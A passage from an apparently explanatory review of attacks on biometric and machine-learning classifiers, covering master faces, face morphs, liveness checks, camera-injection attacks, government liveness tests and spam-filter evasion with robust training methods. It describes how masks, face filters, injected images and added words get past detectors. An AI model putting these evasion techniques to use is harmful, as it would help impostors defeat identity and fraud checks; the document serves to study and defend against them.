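|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace, an open model | 5 | 0.054% | 0.441% |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 0.325% | 1.685% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% |

The largest improvement in any test was 9.5-fold, but both rates were very low (0.076 percent compared with 0.008 percent). Paik and colleagues also tried master faces built for a different model on Amazon's service. Tailoring helped, but not in every test. With 30 attempts, the faces built for the other model matched 0.468 percent of the people in LFW, better than random faces but well below the tailored ones. With five attempts, the faces built for the other model did slightly worse than random faces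 on LFW and slightly better than the tailored faces on a second dataset.

Five tailored faces would open about 1 in 700 accounts on Amazon's service, compared with 1 in 2,000 for random faces. This is a small risk for one phone but a larger one for a door that opens for any enrolled person. If each person has a chance ρ of matching one of the attacker's faces, the chance that at least one of N people matches is

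1 − (1 − ρ)^N

With 1,000 people enrolled and the same threshold, five tailored faces would open the door 76 percent of the time and five random faces 39 percent, so a door system would need a much stricter threshold than a phone. Paik and colleagues submitted digital images and did not attack any system in use. A real attacker would also have to get the faces past a camera and any check for fakes. They suggest services could hinder the attack by adding random noise to their scores.

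Most of the master faces shown look like white men, but they also matched women and people who are not white. The network can place two faces close together even though a person would never confuse them.

### Face morphs

A morph blends photographs of two people into one image that should match both. The attacker presents it at enrollment. For example, one person could apply for a passport with a morphed photo, and an accomplice could then use the passport at an automated border gate. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) describes this as a serious risk to border control. Morphing is less relevant to phones, which usually enroll the owner through their own camera.

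Separating people more widely on the sphere makes master faces harder to find, but it may not stop morphs. Suppose a network separates people so well that any two people's embeddings are at right angles. The point midway between two people has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to each. The highest similarity a single point can have to all of k people is 1/√k, which is about 0.41 for six people and 0.1 for a hundred. A matcher with a threshold of 0.4 would accept the midpoint as either person, but no single point could match all hundred. Real morphs don't land exactly at the midpoint, and real embeddings aren't perfectly separated, so these numbers only illustrate why matching two people is easier than matching many.

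*MorphGuard* (2025) measures success by whether the morph matches both people. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) separately measures the share of morphs accepted as the more similar person and the share accepted as the less similar one. The second share matters more for a shared passport, because the passport is useless to anyone the gate rejects.

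A stricter threshold reduces both shares but also turns away more genuine travelers. *MorphGuard* adds morphs to the training data, with about 250,000 images for each morphing technique. *Face Re-morphing* blends the passport photo with a live image of the traveler and measures how much the similarity changes. The change should differ if the passport photo already contains a second person's face.

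### Likeness is only a proxy for presence

Even a matcher that never confused two people, including identical twins, would accept a good photograph of the account holder. That result would be correct, because a matcher's task is to determine whether two images show the same person. But a login is meant to establish that the account holder is at the camera, and likeness is only a proxy for that.

The proxy works well in ordinary use because people seldom hold someone else's picture up to a phone. Better matching doesn't make the proxy harder to forge and may make it easier, since a matcher that recognizes a phone's owner in dim light or at an odd angle will probably also tolerate the flaws of a printed photo. Fitzsimmons and Czajka relied on this tolerance when they used pictures on a laptop in place of living people.

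A password can serve as evidence of identity because other people don't know it. NIST's login guidelines base authentication on proof that the user possesses one or more secrets. A face is not a secret, and its owner can't replace it after someone copies it. Sharif and colleagues cite studies in which researchers impersonated people with photos from social networks or with 3D-printed masks.

Klare considers genuine photographs a worse threat to remote identity checks than deepfakes, because an attacker can take them from public sources and feed them to the software in place of the camera's image, without having to imitate the account holder's face. If nothing else in the system checks for a live person, faking a likeness takes only the effort of finding a good photograph.

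## Checking that a live person is at the camera

A face matcher will accept a good photograph of the account holder, so a face login needs a second classifier to separate live faces from fakes. This liveness check, known in the standards as presentation attack detection, can use traces of a fake, such as paper texture, or signs of life, such as a pulse.

### What liveness checks measure

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) lists paper texture, screen patterns, and missing depth or natural reflections as the main visual cues. The screen patterns are moiré, wavy stripes that appear because the screen's pixel grid doesn't line up with the camera's grid of light sensors.

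Other checks use movement. A printed photograph can't blink, and a prerecorded video can't respond to a request to turn the head. But software can now swap one face for another in live video. According to the survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), an attacker can perform the requested movement while the software shows it on the victim's face. The survey recommends unpredictable requests with strict time limits because generating the fake takes time, though faster computers will weaken that defense.

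A pulse is visible because each heartbeat slightly changes the amount of blood in the skin, and with it the skin's color. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) describes this signal as missing from prints and replayed videos, and the survey reports that generated video often loses it too. The signal is faint, though, and takes time to measure. At 72 beats per minute, a two-second selfie contains only two or three heartbeats.

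Depth sensors like the one in Face ID work by triangulation. A projector casts dots onto the face, and a camera slightly to one side records where they land. If the projector and camera are a distance b apart and the camera's focal length is f, a dot on a surface at distance z appears shifted by

shift = f · b / z

Suppose f is 500 pixels, b is 25 millimeters and the face is 300 millimeters away. A dot on the cheek shifts by 41.7 pixels, while a dot on the tip of the nose, 25 millimeters closer, shifts by 45.5. On a flat photograph held parallel to the camera at the same distance, every dot shifts by 41.7 pixels. *When AI Meets Wall Street* also describes an attack in which researchers projected calculated light patterns onto a live face so that this kind of sensor computed a false shape.

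| Cue | What it stands for | What would forge it |
|---|---|---|
| No print texture | Skin, not paper | A screen, or a mask with a skin-like surface |
| No moiré | No screen in front of the camera | Any fake without a screen |
| Blinking | A living face | A video, or a photo with the eyes cut out and a person behind it |
| Requested movement | A person responding now | A live face swap |
| Pulse | Blood flowing through skin | Video that reproduces the color changes, or a partial mask that leaves skin visible |
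| Reflected light | The shape and surface of a face | A mask that reflects light as skin does |
| Infrared image | Skin, since screens emit little infrared | A mask of suitable material, or an infrared image fed to the software |
| Depth | A solid face | A mask, or a false pattern of projected light |

Every cue in the table is a proxy for a live person's presence. Depth is harder to fake than blinking, but a mask also has depth, and a mannequin has as much as a person does.

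### Counting two kinds of mistakes

The international standard for testing these checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines one error rate for fakes and one for live faces:

APCER = fakes accepted / fakes presented
BPCER = live faces rejected / live faces presented

APCER and BPCER stand for attack presentation classification error rate and bona fide presentation classification error rate. Researchers often average the two into a half total error rate, which is 50 percent for random guessing. They also report the equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the decision threshold where they match.

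A classifier can have a good average score and still have a serious weakness. In *Exploring Task-Solving Paradigm for Generalized Cross-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a general image-and-text model by rewarding correct answers about which faces were real. The training images contained prints, screen replays and two types of mask. The test collection, SiW-Mv2, contains 14 types of fake, including makeup and partial masks.

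| Detector | Live faces rejected | Fakes accepted | Half total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method based on skin texture | 99.5% | 0.6% | 50.0% |
| General model before the training | 0.1% | 59.7% | 29.9% |
| FLIP, an image model guided by text | 22.6% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| General model after the training | 4.3% | 13.4% | 8.9% |

The texture method rejected nearly every face, live or fake. Before its training, the general model accepted nearly every live face but also about 60 percent of the fakes. Even the best detector, with an average error rate of 8.9 percent, let through more than one fake in eight.

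### New cameras, lighting and fakes

Public collections of fake faces tend to come from a few cameras, printers and rooms, which gives a detector many shortcuts to learn. In *DINOFAS*, Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by concentrating on live faces, which they expect to vary less between collections than fakes do. Their detector adapts a large pretrained image network, learns one reference point for live faces, and scores each image by its distance from that point. Distances range from 0 to 2, and training pulls live faces to within about 0.5 of the point and pushes fakes beyond about 1.6.

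The following results are all for OULU-NPU, a collection of smartphone videos. For the first four rows, the detector was trained on other parts of the same collection.

| What the detector had not seen in training | Average of the two error rates |
|---|---|
| The lighting and background | 1.7% |
| The printers and screens | 1.9% |
| The phone camera | 0.2% |
| All of these at once | 2.9% |
| Anything from this collection | 7.8% |
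| Any real photographs for this task, only synthetic ones | 19.4% |

A new camera made little difference as long as the rest of the data came from the same project. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained on three collections and tested on a fourth, the error averaged 9.1 percent over the four possible combinations, ranging from 3.8 to 17.3 percent. With only synthetic training images, the average was 21.4 percent.

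Better pretraining helps. Feng and colleagues compared 15 pretrained networks on the same four collections and found average AUCs from 76.6 to 96.3 percent. Networks trained on unlabeled images generally did better than those trained with labels. With some additional training techniques, the best network had a half total error rate of 7.6 percent. Larger systems that combine images and language had rates of 1.3 to 3.0 percent in earlier studies. More varied data also helps, since several older detectors made roughly twice as many errors when they trained on two collections instead of three.

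These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Feng and colleagues set the threshold at the equal error point of the test data, whereas an operator has to choose one before the attacks arrive. All four collections also consist mainly of prints and screen replays, so the test measures how well detectors handle new examples of familiar fakes.

Detectors have more trouble with unfamiliar fakes. *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on one of these collections at a time and tested them on two others, with 10 and 14 types of fake. The paper's own method did best, with average error rates of 22.5 and 22.3 percent, and several others did no better than guessing. In the setting where the paper's method did best, its errors were mostly on makeup and on fakes that cover only part of the face. Its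 error rate was below 3 percent on most other types.

This overstates the danger to a phone in some respects. Makeup meant to hide a person's identity won't unlock someone else's account, and the researchers stored each face at only 128 by 128 pixels, which removes fine detail that a phone camera would record. A commercial developer would also train on more than a single collection of prints and replays.

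Fine detail is an unreliable guide. An image is a sum of patterns at different frequencies, from broad shading at the low end to tiny dots at the high end. Moiré and print texture are mostly high-frequency patterns, but so are the traces of a particular camera or compression setting. A detector has learned a frequency shortcut when it relies on frequencies that happen to separate real from fake in its training data. The 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues reviews methods for improving detectors, including suppressing such shortcuts. Their own detector responds more strongly to high frequencies than a text-guided one and also does better on new fakes. High frequencies therefore contain useful evidence as well as shortcuts, and removing them would discard both.

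### Masks bought online

Manasa and colleagues tested a fake that no detector had trained on. They ordered 28 elastic nylon masks from a seller on Etsy, each printed with a photograph of a face. The fabric stretches over the wearer's head, so the printed face has real depth. They used an iPhone 11 Pro to record 25 people and three mannequins wearing the masks on the front or back of the head. The collection has 51,218 images of masks and 3,760 images of 100 people without masks.

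The researchers then ran five published detectors on these images without further training. Each detector had four versions, each trained on a different set of three public collections. The table gives each detector's equal error rate, averaged over its four versions.

| Detector | Person, front | Person, back of head | Mannequin, front | Mannequin, back of head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
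| DGUA | 3.4% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| FLIP | 9.1% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 14.9% |
| LMFD | 12.6% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| GACD | 17.4% | 28.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |

Two of the five detectors worked fairly well, so a new material doesn't necessarily defeat every liveness check. But the results could depend heavily on the training data. For masks worn on the back of the head, the standard deviation of GACD's error rate was 32 points, which was larger than the average. CF had the lowest error rate on people wearing the masks normally, but it was also unstable. When the researchers set its threshold to accept 5 percent of the masks on the front of mannequins, it rejected 29.5 percent of live faces on average, with a standard deviation of 41 points. A buyer could not have predicted how well a particular version would work from the name of the method alone.

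The study used ordinary color images. It did not test whether a face matcher would accept the printed faces as the people they show, and a mask that passes the liveness check must still be accepted by the matcher.

Some detectors appear in several of these studies, so we can compare their results on easier and harder tests. Training data and thresholds vary between studies, so only large differences in results mean much.

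| Detector | New conditions, same collection | New collection, mostly prints and screens | Nylon masks | New collection, 10 or 14 types of fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOFAS | 0.2–2.9% | 9.1% | – | – |
| LMFD | 1.5–3.4% | 13.5% | 9.2–12.6% | – |
| FLIP | – | 3.0% | 5.9–15.7% | 15.5–22.7% |
| FoundPAD | – | 9.7–10.6% | – | 13.6–52.8% |

A fake that takes more effort or money to make isn't always harder to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained their detector on SiW-Mv2 with one type of fake left out each time, then tested it on that type. The error rate was 0.4 percent for silicone masks, but 9.9 percent for printed photographs and 19.6 percent for novelty glasses.

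### Attacks that bypass the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds images to the software in place of the camera's output. Nobody holds paper or a screen up to the camera, so there is no paper texture or moiré to detect. A detector trained on those traces may give a clean digital image an especially high score for showing a live person.

An infrared camera doesn't protect a face login if the software accepts images from any device that identifies itself as a camera. In 2021, researchers at the security company CyberArk built a USB device that identified itself to a Windows computer as a camera. It sent the computer an infrared image of the account holder, and Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login, accepted it. The attack required access to the computer and an infrared image of the account holder. Microsoft released a security update in July of that year. The computer needed to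 check where the image came from, because a better test for skin would not have rejected a real infrared image.

*Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, 2026) describes a toolkit that makes fake photos and videos appear to be a live camera feed on an Android phone. Attackers no longer have to build such tools themselves, and reusing an existing one takes much less effort and skill.

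*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) compared injection with ordinary presentation attacks on European services that check the ages of visitors to adult websites. The researchers replayed images and videos on a screen, and injected them through a simulated phone and a phone with a modified operating system. Each provider failed against at least one combination of method and material, but no single method worked against all of them. Face filters, which anyone can get, bypassed the checks at nine of ten providers. One provider asked users to turn their heads, but this did not stop the attacks, apparently because its software didn't properly check that the face stayed consistent as it moved.

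Banking apps have similar weaknesses, even though a bank must match the face to a particular customer's, while an age check only tests whether the face looks old enough. *When AI Meets Wall Street* cites a security study, LiveBugger, which found that leading commercial liveness services often gave more weight to whether the user performed the right action than to whether the video came from a genuine source.

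In November 2026, the security researchers Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo presented eight months of work on Android face authentication in *The Glass Perimeter*. They examined eight banking and finance apps and five software kits that developers use to add biometric checks to their apps. Laskov (2026), in *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it*, reports that all 13 were vulnerable to at least one of the bypass techniques the pair demonstrated.

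This result shows that vulnerabilities were present throughout a varied group of products, and a vulnerable kit can affect every app that relies on it. Because the result is a count of products rather than attempts, it doesn't mean that every technique worked on every app or that a bypass succeeded each time. A criminal who got past the face check might still have been unable to empty an account, since a bank may also check the device, the password or the transaction.

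Developers can look for signs of injection, such as virtual camera drivers or a modified operating system. These signs are also proxies, and the attacker controls the phone that runs the check. Having the device cryptographically sign the camera's output avoids some of this difficulty.

### Government tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial systems for checking identity remotely. Some liveness checks are active, requiring the user to do something, while passive checks only analyze the image. In an earlier round, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update. The median error rate on screen and print attacks was 2 percent, but one system missed 88 percent of these attacks. Error rates also varied considerably with the model of phone.

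The next round, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, assessed six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three active systems but only one passive system met the department's minimum requirement for stopping fakes. Eight passive systems met the minimum requirement for not rejecting too many real people. For active systems, the limit was rejecting 5 percent of live users.

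| System | Type | Fakes accepted | Live users rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-P 9, from Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| PAD-A 5, from Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| PAD-A 2 | Active | 0% | About 6% | Met the goal |

The times are not directly comparable because DHS timed the whole transaction with real users for active systems, but only the software's processing of previously collected images for passive ones. PAD-A 2 shows the usual trade-off, since it accepted no fakes but exceeded the limit for rejecting live users by about a percentage point. Paravision's system made fewer errors of both kinds than Idemia's, so asking users to do more doesn't necessarily make a check safer.

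Aware's account of its own results again suggests that expensive fakes aren't always the most successful. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, the company says its passive system blocked every attack in class C, which requires the most specialized fakes. Since Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the minimum requirement for stopping fakes, Aware's must have let through too many of the simpler ones. Aware says its active system blocked every attack in the two simpler classes.

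In September 2026, DHS announced that it would extend the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Results on masks and photographs give little idea of how well the same products will detect this material, particularly if attackers inject it.

### Rules for presentation and injection attacks

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers attacks that show an object to the camera. Injection attacks have a separate technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, which the European standards body CEN published in 2024. It treats the method of getting data into the system separately from the fake content. The age-check study supports this division, because its attacks succeeded only when the researchers combined a suitable method with suitable content. A laboratory that tried many deepfakes with only one injection method could miss a weakness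 that another method would expose with an ordinary photograph.

In the United States, NIST's revised digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, also require services that check identity remotely to detect fakes shown to the camera and to take technical measures against injected and forged media. The guidelines apply to federal agencies' online services, though many companies follow them voluntarily.

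Demand for independent testing has grown along with the rules. *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* (Mayhew, 2026) reports that more laboratories are now qualified to run standards-based assessments, as vendors of injection attack detection compete for customers.

### What a passed test proves

Failing a test of this kind is strong evidence against a product, because a system that misses 88 percent of prints and screen replays is unsafe, whatever else it can do. Passing is weaker evidence of safety, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose a laboratory presents one type of fake 150 times and the system rejects it every time. If the true acceptance rate were 2 percent and the attempts were independent, the system would still have a chance of 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5 percent, of rejecting all of them. The laboratory can therefore be fairly confident that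 the rate is below 2 percent, but not that it is zero.

More attempts would narrow that range, but only for the fakes in the test. The overall rate can also mislead. Suppose a system accepts none of four types of fake and 10 percent of a fifth. If the laboratory presents each type equally often, the overall rate is 2 percent. An attacker who discovers this will use only the fifth type and succeed 10 percent of the time. With five independent attempts, the chance of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. A system's worst result for any type of fake is therefore a safer measure than its average.

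An attacker can also use a fake that is not on the test list. Manasa and colleagues found a new type of mask for sale online, and existing detectors had error rates on it from 2 to 28 percent. Nobody could have calculated a given detector's error rate on the mask from the older prints and replays. The researchers in the age-check study went further and searched for a combination that worked against each provider. They note that whoever finds such a combination can package or automate it for others. A certificate based on a fixed set of fakes can show that those fakes rarely work, which is useful against impostors who use common ones. But it gives no upper limit on the success rate of someone who can buy the same product, test new fakes against it in private, and attack only after finding one that works.

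## Training classifiers to withstand manipulation

After a successful attack, developers usually collect examples of it and retrain the classifier. They can also predict how people will respond to a classifier and train it with that response in mind, or limit which features it may use.

### Retraining and its lag

Retraining restored both of Lowd and Meek's filters, but only against simulated spammers who kept using their old word lists, whereas real spammers look for new ones. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, call repeated retraining a weak solution, because spammers evade a filter quickly while the provider has to label a large number of new messages. The invisible-character campaign that Microsoft described grew to over a million messages within a day. A provider that needed a week to label examples and retrain would have been too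 late to stop millions of them.

Retraining can fail even without a delay. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates people who respond to a published rule by changing three behaviors. The first behavior predicts the outcome best but is the easiest to change, and half of the people can change their behavior ten times as easily as the rest. After each round, the simulation refits the rule to the latest data.

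| Rule | Squared error on its training data | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained three times | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Trained to anticipate the response | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The original rule gave the first behavior a large weight, so people changed that behavior, and it stopped predicting anything. Retraining then reduced its weight to almost zero, which removed the reason to change it. In the next round's data the behavior looked like an excellent predictor again, so retraining raised its weight again. Each retrained rule did well on its own training data, so a developer who checked only that data would have noticed nothing wrong.

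The researchers chose settings for their simulation that make gaming very damaging, and retraining doesn't always repeat without improving. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, ran a similar simulation in which each new rule used the data from all previous rounds. The error fell from 3,961 to 8.4 after two retrainings and to 2.0 after a thousand, close to the 1.9 of a rule designed from the start to account for gaming. Keeping old data helps, but the first rules still make very bad decisions.

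### A filter that expects the spammer's reply

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, built a spam filter that anticipates one round of disguise. They start with an ordinary naive Bayes filter and give the spammer a forging cost for each change and a gain for each delivered message. The spammer finds the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through and makes them if they cost less than the gain. The new filter reverses this calculation. For each incoming email x′, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that a spammer would have turned into x′:

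P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. P(x′ | wanted mail) stays the same because ordinary senders don't disguise their messages.

Suppose a mailbox receives two kinds of email that mention a sales offer.

| Kind of email | Wanted | Spam before disguise | Spam after disguise |
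|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| Offer with office words added | 20 | 2 | 92 |

An ordinary filter junks plain offers and delivers those padded with office words. Once spammers add such words, it catches no spam and still junks five wanted emails. The anticipating filter instead junks padded offers and delivers plain ones, because any spammer would have padded them. It catches all the spam but also junks 20 wanted emails.

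Dalvi and colleagues lost far less wanted mail than this in their tests. Real emails contain many words, and a spammer who changes as little as possible stops as soon as the message gets through, so disguised spam ends up just past the decision boundary, where there is little wanted mail. One test used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a mailing list about linguistics. The simulated spammer could add or replace up to 20 words.

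| Filter and attack | Spam missed | Wanted mail junked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, words added | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipating filter, words added | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipating filter, words replaced by synonyms | 164 | 1 |

When the spammer added words, the anticipating filter missed about as much spam as the ordinary filter missed without any attack. This result depends on the spammer knowing the original filter's probabilities and the provider knowing the spammer's costs and gain. Dalvi and colleagues concede that such complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, though they expect each side to be able to make a rough guess.

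The filter also depends on the spammer responding exactly as predicted. The paper shows mathematically that undoing any one change in an optimally disguised message would get it classified as spam, and the filter uses this pattern to recognize disguises. If a spammer added a few more words than necessary, the message would no longer fit the pattern, and the filter would deliver it.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the experiment for many rounds, with the spammer relearning the filter in each one. When the spammer could only add words, the two sides never reached a stable state. Good words stopped helping the spammer once they appeared in a lot of spam, so the spammer dropped them. They then became signs of wanted mail again, and the spammer went back to them. The anticipating filter did much better than the ordinary one in every round, but its performance alternated between two levels.

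### Giving manipulable data less weight

A designer can avoid these cycles by committing to a rule that still works after people have responded to it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that such a rule should give manipulable data less weight than their predictive value seems to justify.

In their model, a designer wants to estimate a quality η but sees only x, which people can inflate. How much a person inflates x depends on that person's gaming ability γ and on β, the weight that the published rule gives to x:

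x = η + βγ

The designer's estimate is βx. Suppose η and γ are independent and average zero, and the variance of γ is twice that of η. Measured in units of η's variance, the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + 2β⁴

The first term is the error from giving x too little weight. The second is the noise from gaming. It grows very quickly with β because a larger weight makes people inflate x more and passes more of that inflation into the estimate.

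If nobody games, x equals η and the best weight is 1. A naive designer who publishes that weight gets an error of 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring x and giving everyone the average. The designer can then refit the rule to the new data. The weight that best fits data generated under a weight of β is 1/(1 + 2β²), so repeated refitting moves the weight from 1 to 0.33, 0.82, 0.43 and 0.73, and it slowly settles near 0.59.

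| Published weight | Error | Weight that would fit the resulting data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

A weight of 0.59 best fits the data the rule produces at that weight, so refitting leaves it unchanged. But a weight of 0.5 is better. Because 0.59 is the best fit for those data, lowering the weight slightly barely worsens the fit, while it noticeably reduces gaming.

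The designer then has to keep the published weight at 0.5, even though 0.67 would fit the data better. Raising the weight would reduce the error from 0.375 to 0.33 if people kept behaving as before, but they would soon respond to the change, and the error would rise to 0.51. Frankel and Kartik therefore say that the better rule requires commitment. They add that a firm with many competitors may be unable to commit, because a bank that deliberately makes less use of credit data than its rivals puts itself at a disadvantage.

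The loss occurs because some people can game x more than others. If everyone inflated x by the same amount, the designer could correct for it by raising the threshold, as the school in Hardt and colleagues' example did when it required more books. When the amounts differ, a high x could mean high quality or skillful gaming, and no threshold can separate the two.

### A field experiment in Kenya

The Kenyan study by Björkegren and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on people who had money at stake. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of how they used their phones. The app imitated lending apps popular in Kenya, which use such data to set credit limits. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead.

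They first measured forging costs. In some weeks people used their phones as usual. In others the app offered each person a randomly chosen payment for one behavior, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to a maximum. The researchers assumed that changing a behavior by an amount d costs ½cd², where c differs between behaviors. Someone who earns β for each additional action gains βd − ½cd², which is highest at

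d = β/c

The size of the response to a known payment therefore reveals c.

| Behavior | Estimated c | Added actions for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Behaviors that depend on other people were harder to change, and so were complex measures such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th.

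The researchers then trained two rules to predict characteristics such as income. They trained the first with LASSO, a common method that keeps only the most predictive features. They trained the second to minimize the error after each behavior had shifted by the amount the estimated costs implied. For income, the first rule subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent, while the second subtracted only 0.11. The second rule also dropped incoming texts and used evening texts, which are harder to change. The weight on outgoing calls changed less, from 0.63 in the first rule to 0.54 in the second.

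In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of, for example, a high earner. Some participants learned only the goal. Others also saw the weights and got a calculator that showed how much each change would earn them. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the payments, pooled over all the characteristics.

| Rule | No incentive to game | Goal known, weights secret | Weights disclosed |
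|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Anticipating | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

The anticipating rule performed slightly worse than the standard rule on ungamed data, as the theory predicts, but 11 percent better once people knew the weights. Disclosing the weights increased the standard rule's error by 23 percent, while replacing the secret standard rule with a disclosed anticipating rule increased error by only 9 percent. For income alone, the anticipating rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

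This is much better evidence than a simulation, but the predictions were poor to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The cost model ranked the two rules correctly but overestimated the damage from gaming, predicting an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule.

Measuring costs this way takes weeks of paid experiments. As an alternative, the researchers asked 171 people, some of them experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guessed costs had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses still did much better than the standard rule for income, but slightly worse for intelligence. The costs discussed in earlier sections, which other researchers assigned to phishing sites and spam, were also estimates and may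 be no more accurate. Björkegren and colleagues (2026) report in an online appendix that a cheaper experiment could work, because one randomly chosen week per person gave almost the same average costs.

A simpler defense is to drop every feature that is easy to change. In the researchers' simulations, this sometimes made predictions worse, because even easily changed features contain some information. A rule designed to account for manipulation keeps these features but gives them less weight.

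### Restricting how features count

When nobody can measure how hard each feature is to forge, a developer can still restrict how a classifier uses its features, for example by spreading the weight over many of them. Suppose a spam email shows twelve suspicious features, each with a positive weight, and a filter junks anything that scores above 7.5. In one filter, two of the features have a weight of 5 and the other ten have 0.2. In another, all twelve have a weight of 1. Both filters give the email a score of 12. The spammer can get past the first by removing one of the heavily weighted features, but has to remove five features to get past the second.

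Spreading weight across features protects against an attacker who makes a few large changes, but not against one who makes many small ones. If the attacker could weaken all twelve features by half, both scores would fall to 6. Spreading the weight more evenly over pixels therefore doesn't protect against an image attack that slightly alters every pixel.

A monotonic model protects against added content. Its score can rise or stay the same when someone adds something to the input, but can never fall:

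score(x with anything added) ≥ score(x)

The simplest monotonic classifier is a linear one whose features record the presence of words and whose weights can't be negative. Adding good words to an email therefore can't lower its spam score. In the earlier example, five good words got an email with three spam words past a naive Bayes filter, but a monotonic filter would leave its odds of being spam at 1,000 to 1. The hidden stories that Barracuda found would also fail against a monotonic classifier, as would the game strings that got malicious programs past Cylance's antivirus product.

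The drawback is that honest senders can't use ordinary words to offset suspicious ones either. If a worker forwards that email to a colleague and adds ten ordinary office words, each three times as common in legitimate mail, the naive Bayes filter lowers the odds of spam to about 1 in 59 and delivers it, while the monotonic filter sends it to the junk folder. Spammers can also still evade a monotonic model by removing the words that raise their score. They can disguise those words, or put the whole message in an image, which removes nearly every word from the text.

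To withstand attackers who remove telltale features, a classifier needs features that the attack can't work without. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong and colleagues (2017) call a feature conserved if changing it on its own would stop a malicious file from working. They trained detectors of malicious PDF files on simulated attacks that altered lists of features instead of real files. Such attacks are fast but can produce a "malicious" file that no longer does harm, so the detector may learn to resist attacks that nobody could carry out. When the researchers barred the simulated attacker from changing conserved features, training became effective against attacks on real files. The detectors also withstood attacks designed to defeat the conserved features.

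### Attackers who substitute one feature for another

In spam, few individual words are conserved in this sense. Li and Vorobeychik point out that spammers can replace "money" with "cash", or "clearance" with "claerance", and keep the message nearly the same. Engineers usually try to keep a classifier small. They may drop "cash" because "money" already provides most of the information, which leaves the spammer a substitute that the filter ignores.

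The researchers tested naive Bayes, a neural network and two other classifiers on a large collection of company email, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features. Without an attack, each classifier's error stopped falling after a certain number of words. Under attack, the best number of words was generally higher. When the simulated spammer could also replace words with similar ones, attacks took fewer changes and errors increased further.

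One remedy is to treat a group of interchangeable words as a single feature, which is present if any word in the group appears. This often did much better on the company email than two published methods designed to withstand adversaries, but it did relatively poorly on the linguistics mailing list. A more elaborate method, which simulated during training how attackers would respond to the classifier, had the lowest error in every comparison. It used more features when the attackers could send more test messages. However, the attackers in the evaluation used the same search method as those simulated in training.

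People behave differently from simulated attackers. *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, 2016) reports an experiment in which 265 online workers edited spam to get it past a naive Bayes filter that used 500 words. They had 20 tries and earned between $1 and $5, depending on how little they changed the original. Less than 3 percent of edits used synonyms, while over 45 percent replaced a word with one that differed by only one or two letters. Some of these replacements may have been coincidental, since many short words are similar.

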